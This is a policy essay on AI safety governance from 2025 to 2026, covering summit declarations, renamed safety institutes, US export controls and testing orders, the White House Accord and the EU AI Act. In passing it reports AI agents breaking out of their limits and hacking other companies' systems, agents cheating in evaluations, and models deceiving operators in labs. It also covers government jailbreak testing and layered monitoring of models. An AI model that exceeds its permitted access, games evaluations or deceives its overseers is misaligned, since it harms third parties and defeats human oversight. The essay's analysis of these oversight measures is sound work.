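France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. According to Reuters, the priorities in its final statement included making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and sustainable for people and the planet. Safety was now one of several aims, and the statement contained none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories, including China and the African Union Commission.

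The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. The American delegation gave no immediate reason, though Vice President J.D. Vance had argued in his speech there for talking about opportunity instead of safety. A British spokesperson told reporters that the text lacked practical detail on global governance. British officials also thought it did too little on national security.

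India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The full text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", but it contains "voluntary" ten times. The participants came closest to discussing danger when they noted that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". Most of the text is about access to computing, skills, energy and scientific research. This reflects the interests of India, the first developing country to host the summit, since a government with no frontier developer may find the price of computing a more immediate problem than the behaviour of an unreleased American model.

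The embassy lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later put the total at 91. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed.

### "Safety" disappears from three names

Between February and December 2025, the British institute, the American centre and the international network removed "safety" from their names. The American centre changed its name again in 2026.

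| Date | Old name | New name | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | To reflect its focus on risks with security implications |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | To stop "censorship and regulations" from limiting innovators |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | To reflect long-term priorities and the pace of AI development |
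| Autumn 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | To follow a presidential order replacing the term "AI" |

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the first change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a new team that would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child abuse images. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

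Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other projects in his department would deal with bias. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not just from people who misuse them. Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit, although his announcement in Munich had emphasized crime and weapons much more.

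Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He said that people still needed to know how AI affected inequality, jobs and the environment, and that the government had earlier promised to examine a wider range of harms.

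The American change was more openly political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". That phrase clearly covers a model that finds flaws in software, but officials could disagree about whether it covers a model that has deceived its operators only in a laboratory.

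Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*. The advocacy group ARI welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

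The network's ten members launched it in 2024 to "advance AI safety" and minimise harm, and all ten stayed when it changed its name. In December 2025 the UK government presented the network as a way to build public trust, which it said was vital to AI adoption and so to growth and jobs.

### Who each message is for

The warning about catastrophe was meant mainly to persuade other governments to spend time and money on a danger they had not yet seen. It also appeals to scientists, who may accept a lower salary to work on something they think could save many lives. But a politician who warns of disaster looks foolish if nothing happens for several years, and opponents can dismiss the danger as speculative. Kratsios (2026) did so for the White House in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, criticising international forums for their "general atmosphere of fear".

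This work is easier to justify to defence officials, allied ministers and voters worried about crime when governments present it as national security. National security has established budgets, and few politicians want to oppose it. The framing also makes secrecy seem normal, even between members of the same testing network.

Governments argue that safety research promotes trust and adoption when they address finance ministries, businesses and countries that want the benefits of AI. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, it claimed that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", but it offered no evidence that doubts about alignment were keeping organisations from using AI. A hospital may hesitate to buy a chatbot because it invents drug doses or costs too much to connect to patient records. Research on whether a much more capable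 system would deceive its operators would solve neither problem, though it could matter enormously later.

Building confidence in AI can also conflict with testing it honestly. UK AISI's finding that OpenAI's models could break into a defended network gave cautious companies a reason to wait before giving such models access to their systems. That result would be unwelcome if a minister judged the institute by how quickly businesses adopted AI, but useful if the minister judged it by whether people had good reasons for their trust.

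The US government aims its competitive message at American companies, Congress and foreign customers. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it describes a race it intends to win and predicts that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards". Kratsios made the same case to buyers in New Delhi, where he offered countries American technology that they could own and adapt to local languages. There he also announced the AI agent standards initiative, as part of a package to encourage adoption that included loans to help developing countries import American AI. The initiative is a NIST engineering project to make agents secure, but the White House also uses it to help sell them.

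Besides testing models, the centre has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international standards. If Brazil were considering a law requiring an outside test before a model's release, few bodies would know more about how to run such a test, but the centre's mission would also give it a reason to argue that voluntary tests were enough. Brazilian officials could use its technical findings while being more careful with its policy advice.

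Officials often put several of these messages in one announcement. In its press release on alignment, the British government promised economic growth, national security and better public services. It also quoted Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, who warned that highly capable systems could act "beyond our ability to control".

### Did the work change too?

UK AISI's main tests continued under its new name. In November 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested the biological, hacking and software development abilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strength of its safeguards. In July 2026 the same two institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The British cyber ranges became much harder between the two tests, mainly because the models had improved.

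Judging by its grants, the AI Security Institute has spent more on loss of control, the problem most people associate with the word "safety", than it did when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The first round of its Alignment Project was nearly seven times the size of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the only grant programme it had opened before the renaming.

When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle later removed bias from the list. Other parts of government would now have to investigate if, for example, a benefits office used a model that wrongly accused one ethnic group of fraud more often than others. It is hard to say how much research was lost, because the institute had already put much of its effort into weapons, hacking and safeguards. It did not abandon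 social questions altogether, since it later published its study of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

The American centre has no comparable grant programme, so only its tests and guidance can be compared. Its remit covered individual rights as well as national security and public safety until June 2025, when rights were dropped. The centre later took up political bias again, this time as a concern about foreign propaganda. In September 2025, for example, it measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government.

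The centre studies loss of control, even though its mission does not mention the problem. NIST lists a research blog post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, and the centre helped write the October 2026 guidance on control incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an agent acting against its instructions was clearly a demonstrable risk.

ARI was mostly right about the centre's testing, which survived and may have expanded. Carvao was right about its role abroad, because the centre has a duty to oppose foreign regulation that the old institute did not have. Neither laboratory's record shows that a new name changed its research, because governments were also changing their priorities and models were becoming more capable at the time.

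The United States had stopped taking part in the network's joint tests before the network dropped "safety" from its name, which suggests that names tend to change after the work does.

### "Super Intelligence" meets the Manchester Compact

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies may not "acknowledge" the old term where the order applies. But the order uses the existing legal definition of AI to define Super Intelligence, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), so only the name has changed. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

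On 4 December, Trump called the new term, "super intelligence", much more accurate: "It's not artificial, it's super." NASA has retitled a 2024 explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), but Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies still use "AI". The centre at NIST kept nearly the same mission it received in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

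The term "superintelligence" is more awkward abroad, because researchers have long used it for a hypothetical system far better than people at almost everything. A Japanese official reading NIST's draft guidance on "SI-driven uplift" could reasonably think it concerned only such a system, but it also covers chatbots already on sale. American diplomats who want to discuss machines that surpass people will need another word for them.

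They may have to discuss them soon. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI might be approaching the point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had received a letter about the growing risks from UK AISI, which he asked the institute to publish. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and he will host their summit in the city that November, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

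The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for good purposes, such as medicine, and kept from "bad actors".

Burnham has returned to the language of the Bletchley Declaration, emphasising safety and human control. His proposals for incident reporting and independent checks go further than the declaration, in which governments only encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans. But he has not yet said how quickly developers would have to report incidents, who would choose the independent experts, or whether companies could refuse them access.

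### Does softer language help?

The best evidence in favour of softer language is that the United States refused to sign in Paris and then signed in New Delhi. It also stayed in the testing network after the network dropped "safety" from its name. A government that stays involved can sign something stronger later. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the American endorsement noteworthy, given the Trump administration's withdrawal from several international organisations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the most important thing about the New Delhi commitments was that there were "any commitments at all". He wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

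Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, drew the opposite conclusion from the US signature. She argued that if the United States could accept the New Delhi text after refusing the one in Paris, the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would not meaningfully protect the public. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported both reactions. The day before India released the declaration, Kratsios had told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so his government evidently did not expect its signature to restrict it.

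Summit statements with milder warnings have not always won wider support. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley text, which warned of catastrophe, but the United States rejected the Paris statement, which contained less about extreme danger. The main difference was that Trump had replaced Joe Biden, and his officials disliked other parts of the agenda too. In New Delhi, Kratsios complained about "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", so the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title of the Paris statement may have put them off as much as anything about safety.

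Britain's choices are also hard to explain by wording alone. It declined to sign the Paris text, complaining that it was not practical enough, but then signed one in New Delhi made up largely of voluntary initiatives. Both times it made the same choice as the United States. Ministers may have changed their minds, but a wish to stay close to the United States would explain the pattern at least as well.

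Softer wording has probably done more harm to the declarations than to the laboratories' work. UK AISI could drop "safety" from its name and still spend more on alignment because its work consists of tests and research, whereas a declaration consists only of words. In Seoul, ministers agreed to produce the thresholds by a set date, so anyone could see in Paris that they had not. A statement that security "remains important" contains no commitment that anyone could later check.

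Burnham faces this problem in a group that includes the United States, China and Russia, and that normally issues declarations only when every member agrees. He could get firmer commitments from a smaller group of willing countries, but it might leave out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Prompt incident reporting looks like the most promising of his four guardrails. American agencies already advise developers to tell the government when an agent breaks out of its limits, so the United States could accept a common deadline without changing its view of global governance. Other countries could then check whether companies met the deadline.

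## Where does voluntary cooperation become regulation?

Burnham wants independent experts to check developers' work, but he has not said whether a developer could refuse. In the European Union, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses an official evaluation. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

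### What the EU can demand

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has to document how it built the model and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

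The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of this work. It employs engineers as well as lawyers, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that looks dangerous. The Office would usually begin an investigation by asking the developer for documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model.

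The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million

The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model as well as for breaking the other rules. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would be $390 million, nearly twice the full value of its Pentagon contract.

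The EU AI Act is binding, but developers can choose whether to sign its code of practice, which independent experts wrote to give them a simple way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance with the Act by other means.

The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If an agent broke out of a developer's own test and into another company's computers, the developer could argue that the Act did not apply. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

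### Four questions for any scheme

Readers can judge how voluntary a scheme is by asking whether a developer may refuse, what happens if it does, whether the criteria are public, and whether it can appeal against a decision. The scheme's official description is a poor guide, because governments have reasons to call a scheme voluntary even when companies feel they have no choice.

| Scheme | May a developer refuse? | Cost of refusal | Are the criteria public? | Appeal |
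|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, if it sells in the EU | A fine, or loss of the EU market | Yes, in the Act and official guidance | Yes, to the EU courts |
| UK AISI testing | Yes | No penalty, but no private warning of flaws | Partly; the institute publishes many methods but keeps some results private | Nothing to appeal, since the institute cannot block a release |
| US centre's agreements | Yes | No stated penalty | Only the general purposes | Nothing to appeal |
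| June 2026 US framework for early access | Officially yes | Not stated; developers have seen the government use export controls | No | The order creates no right to one |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Yes | Embarrassment, and perhaps official displeasure | The four commitments are public, but the detailed standards do not exist yet | Nothing to appeal |

The first two questions show whether a scheme amounts to regulation. The other two show whether it is fair, but an unfair scheme can be just as compulsory as a fair one.

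The American centre's agreements are harder to classify than the table suggests. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. A developer that declined a test wouldn't break any rule, but it would be refusing a request from the department that withdrew Anthropic's models in June.

### The June order

The Trump administration became more interested in frontier models after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws. In May, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned against making companies submit models for approval. The institute argued that if developers needed approval to earn revenue from a model, officials could extract concessions, including on what the model may output. It preferred the existing voluntary testing.

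President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. He had declined to sign an almost identical draft with a 90-day review, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The final order cut the review to 30 days.

Under the order, agencies were to design a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the government would help choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the public might have to wait longer.

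The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lawyers writing for Just Security, an online law journal, explained that it could not have authorised one anyway, because the president would have needed the power to do so from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order nevertheless creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which is what a licensing system would need most.

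Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publicly called the order an important step. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions", with advice from experts and the public.

### The ban, and the launch that followed

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. The controls barred foreigners from using the models. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

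Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, and Anthropic could hardly have checked every customer's nationality in that time. Customers got the models back on 1 July, after 19 days.

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, while the ban was still in force, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

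No published order required OpenAI to wait, but it had good reason to agree because the government had just taken a rival's newest products off the market at very short notice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the ban on Anthropic's models an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model. The centre is a liberal advocacy group and a frequent critic of Trump, but some analysts outside his usual opposition agreed. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), for example, argues that the supposedly voluntary programme was really compulsory preapproval.

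A licensing authority normally publishes its requirements, and a company that meets them can expect a licence. The administration published no requirements and gave developers no such assurance. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes it as the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the release. One ban and one delayed launch are few cases from which to infer a system, but they are enough to make a developer ask the White House before its next launch, much as a licensing system would.

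The export controls kept a product off the market, which is half of what defines regulation, but they included no rule that a developer could have read beforehand and followed.

Anthropic also had little chance of a quick appeal. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a company challenging one would probably have to argue that the government had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers.

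The administration may still have been right about the models. A peer told the House of Lords that American officials had acted because of security flaws, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Outsiders cannot judge, because the US government published neither its evidence nor its test.

### A framework nobody outside can read

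The administration reportedly finished the framework for early access at the beginning of August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A month later, Conner wrote on the law site Lawfare that the unknowns included which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

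The question about foreign governments matters most to Britain. An American official defended September's request to withhold new models from UK AISI by saying it was existing policy. If that policy is in the framework, British ministers are depending on a document they may never have read.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and the questions might help an attacker. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure. Without revealing anything about hacking, the government could say who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a developer can object.

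Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out, and public criteria would give people less reason to suspect it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which his family has invested. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI still had to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and there is no evidence that the gift affected any decision.

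### The White House Accord

By September the administration was under pressure to do more, because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. On 29 September Trump met the companies' leaders and signed a document with six of them: OpenAI's Brockman, Anthropic's Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

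Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length from the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to four layers of control. The company first monitors its own models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are entering computer systems they shouldn't. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes an independent assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

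Large banks use a similar arrangement, in which risk managers check the traders' work and auditors check the risk managers' work. But banks also have a regulator that can inspect the whole system and close them down, and the Accord has no equivalent. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did accept that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

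In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to put the Accord into practice. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One vice chair, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic, so Anthropic may find it harder than its rivals to treat the force's requests as optional.

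The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the force met the six companies and agreed some, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
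| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The pledges are still voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors also have to be in place a month before the standards they will presumably check against. Each company appears to choose its own auditor and set its own minimum, so two companies could both report full compliance after doing very different things. Still, anyone can check on 1 January whether all six companies have named an auditor, and most summit declarations are harder to verify.

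A voluntary promise can also become partly enforceable once a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another of the task force's vice chairs. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would risk a lawsuit, but one that openly abandoned the Accord probably would not.

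The task force may go further and let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have had such a body for decades. FINRA, a private organisation, writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can expel them. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked a ruling could resign from the organisation.

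### Should the testers have legal powers?

Britain is debating whether to give UK AISI the power to stop a model's release. In June, a peer told the House of Lords that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but did not discuss the flaws.

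If the peer's account is right, the voluntary system worked as intended. The institute found a problem and told the developer, and the developer made its own decision. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious the flaw was, which the public doesn't know. Every safeguard has some weakness, so a law that let the government block any model with a known flaw would let it block every model, unless the law set a threshold for how serious the flaw must be.

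Legal powers would also help when a developer does not take part at all, as when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies similar gaps in the American framework, where major developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

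LawAI, a legal research institute, wants powers that apply after something has gone wrong. Its US policy director, Mackenzie Arnold, argued after the recent escapes of AI agents that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reports, government investigations of serious incidents and more information about how companies use models internally. These measures would not delay any product, and they would apply to models that a company never sells, which a power over releases would not cover.

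Developers might also benefit from a law. The events of June showed that a government without a specific AI law can remove a model by using a power that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic, itself a developer, has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

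The first argument against giving these powers to a testing institute is that developers might trust it less. Developers now give it access to versions of their models with the safeguards switched off and let its staff look for the most serious problems. If the same staff could then ban the product, the company's lawyers would want to approve every exchange and might hand over only what the law required. The institute would be guaranteed a minimum level of access but could lose the informal help it needs to test models well.

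Testing would probably be slower as well. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. A regulator that wants to stop a sale has to tell the company why, give it time to reply and collect evidence that will hold up in court. It could publish quick findings and make its legal decisions later, but a company facing a ban would have good reason to challenge the findings before those decisions were made.

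As a regulator, the institute would also be judging its own research. It openly admitted the setup error in its November test of OpenAI's models, as a research laboratory should. If a ban had depended on the result, OpenAI would have led its appeal with that admission, and the institute's staff would have had reason to play the error down. The institute also accepts money from OpenAI and Anthropic for its grants, which would look much worse if it regulated them.

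### A separate regulator

These objections apply less to a separate regulator that uses the laboratory's findings. British aviation works roughly this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed but does not punish anyone, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. South Korea divides AI work similarly, with its institute doing the technical work and the science ministry enforcing the law.

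A British regulator might require a developer to submit a model to UK AISI, which would test it and write a report. The regulator would then hear the developer's objections, perhaps ask another laboratory to repeat the most important result, and decide whether the release could go ahead. The developer could appeal to a tribunal. If the test were faulty, the regulator could reject it without having to defend its own work.

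Separating testing from enforcement would not fully preserve developers' trust, because they would know that the regulator might see the findings. Parliament could limit the loss of trust by requiring the institute to pass on only the most serious results and keep the rest confidential with the company. Parliament would also need to give the regulator its own experts, or the regulator would have to approve whatever the institute wrote. The EU put testing and enforcement in one office, but it reduced the same problem by letting the office appoint outside evaluators.

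On balance, the separate regulator seems the better choice for Britain, because the country already has a respected laboratory with good informal access to protect. A country starting from nothing might reasonably copy the EU, since two organisations would compete for the same few experts. Neither design would give Britain access to a model that the American government refused to let out.

### Where ministers and Congress stand

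British ministers have moved from rejecting new powers to leaving the question open. In June the minister in the Lords answered the call for a power over releases by defending the existing regulators, who each oversee AI in their own sector. On 23 September the AI minister wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

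A month later, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would be an international agreement and would not by itself give the institute any power under British law.

In the United States, members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

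| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

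The MONITOR Act is the closest to ordinary licensing and would openly create the requirement that Trump's June order disclaimed. The SAFE AI Act would give officials the best view of models that companies use only internally, because its evaluators would already be on site. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a dangerous model, but developers would have less guidance on how to avoid this.

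These proposals have little time left, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

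## Do these programmes change what developers do?

Congress and Parliament have not given government testers legal powers, so testing makes models safer only if developers choose to act on the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixing flaws that government testers found. It is hard to tell how often this happens or what the companies would have done without the tests.

### What would count as evidence

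The most convincing evidence that these programmes change what developers do would be a record of a government tester finding a flaw and reporting it, the developer fixing it, and the tester then trying and failing to exploit it again. Other evidence would be a developer delaying or changing a release because of a test, or adopting a government laboratory's method.

Comparing developers that share their models with those that don't is less reliable, because companies choose whether to take part. The three chief executives who agreed to testing in 2023 were already uneasy. Sunak told The New York Times that the speed of progress had surprised even them. Companies with uneasy leaders would probably have fixed more flaws than their rivals even without the testing.

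Suppose that developers who share their models fix 90% of serious flaws within a month, and developers who don't share fix 50%. The gap of 40 percentage points looks like a large benefit from testing. But if the first group already fixed 85% before it joined, and the second group improved from 45% over the same period, the estimated benefit is

(90 − 85) − (50 − 45) = 0

Nobody publishes the figures needed to do this calculation for real companies. Secrecy could also lead outsiders to overestimate or underestimate the programmes' effect. Some of a laboratory's successes stay hidden because it can't publicise a repair if describing it would help attackers, but the warnings that companies ignored also stay hidden.

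### Flaws that developers fixed

One of the best-documented cases concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the American centre early access in July 2025 so that its staff could learn how the system worked. The staff later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed both flaws within one business day of the centre's report.

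This case involves a named product, two specific flaws and a quick repair. But the testers found the flaws after the release, so people were using the product while it was vulnerable. OpenAI also rewards independent researchers who report security flaws, and one of them might eventually have found these two.

UK AISI also worked with OpenAI on the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025, its staff submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said that some led to engineering changes, some to stricter enforcement of its rules and others to more training for the filters that check conversations. It described repeated rounds in which the institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and testing began again. This is a nearly complete account of how flaws were found, fixed and retested, although OpenAI did not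 publish the result of each retest.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had examined early versions of the filters that protect its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and one of their attacks worked for a wide range of harmful questions. Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of blocking only that attack. A redesign is better evidence of influence than a patch because it takes more work and protects against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

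Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative and that chose which flaws to describe. But the accounts include details that would have been risky to invent, because the two government laboratories could have contradicted them.

In the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, makes the broader claim that the institute works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before many people use a system. The government also reported on its tests for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. Its testers needed minutes to find one for one generation of models but several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold increase.

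This increase is encouraging, but the testing may not have caused it. The companies were strengthening their defences against biological misuse at the time, partly because their own safety policies required it. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested. The weaknesses were worse outside heavily defended subjects such as biology. Government testing may therefore be leading developers to improve most in the areas it focuses on, or developers and testers may both be worried about the same risks.

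### What a count of flaws leaves out

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI's testers found, a figure they take from the science department's accounts. This shows that the testers were busy and skilled, but not how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed.

It also matters whether the developers already knew about the flaws. If an institute reported 36 flaws and the companies' own staff had already found 30 of them, the institute added six. Those six might still justify the programme if one of them would have let a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. The department could publish this information without helping attackers if it gave only the number of flaws at each level of severity, the share that were new to the developer, and the share that the institute could no longer exploit three months later.

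The American record has the same gap. When NIST announced in May how many evaluations its centre had done, it did not identify any product that a developer had improved as a result.

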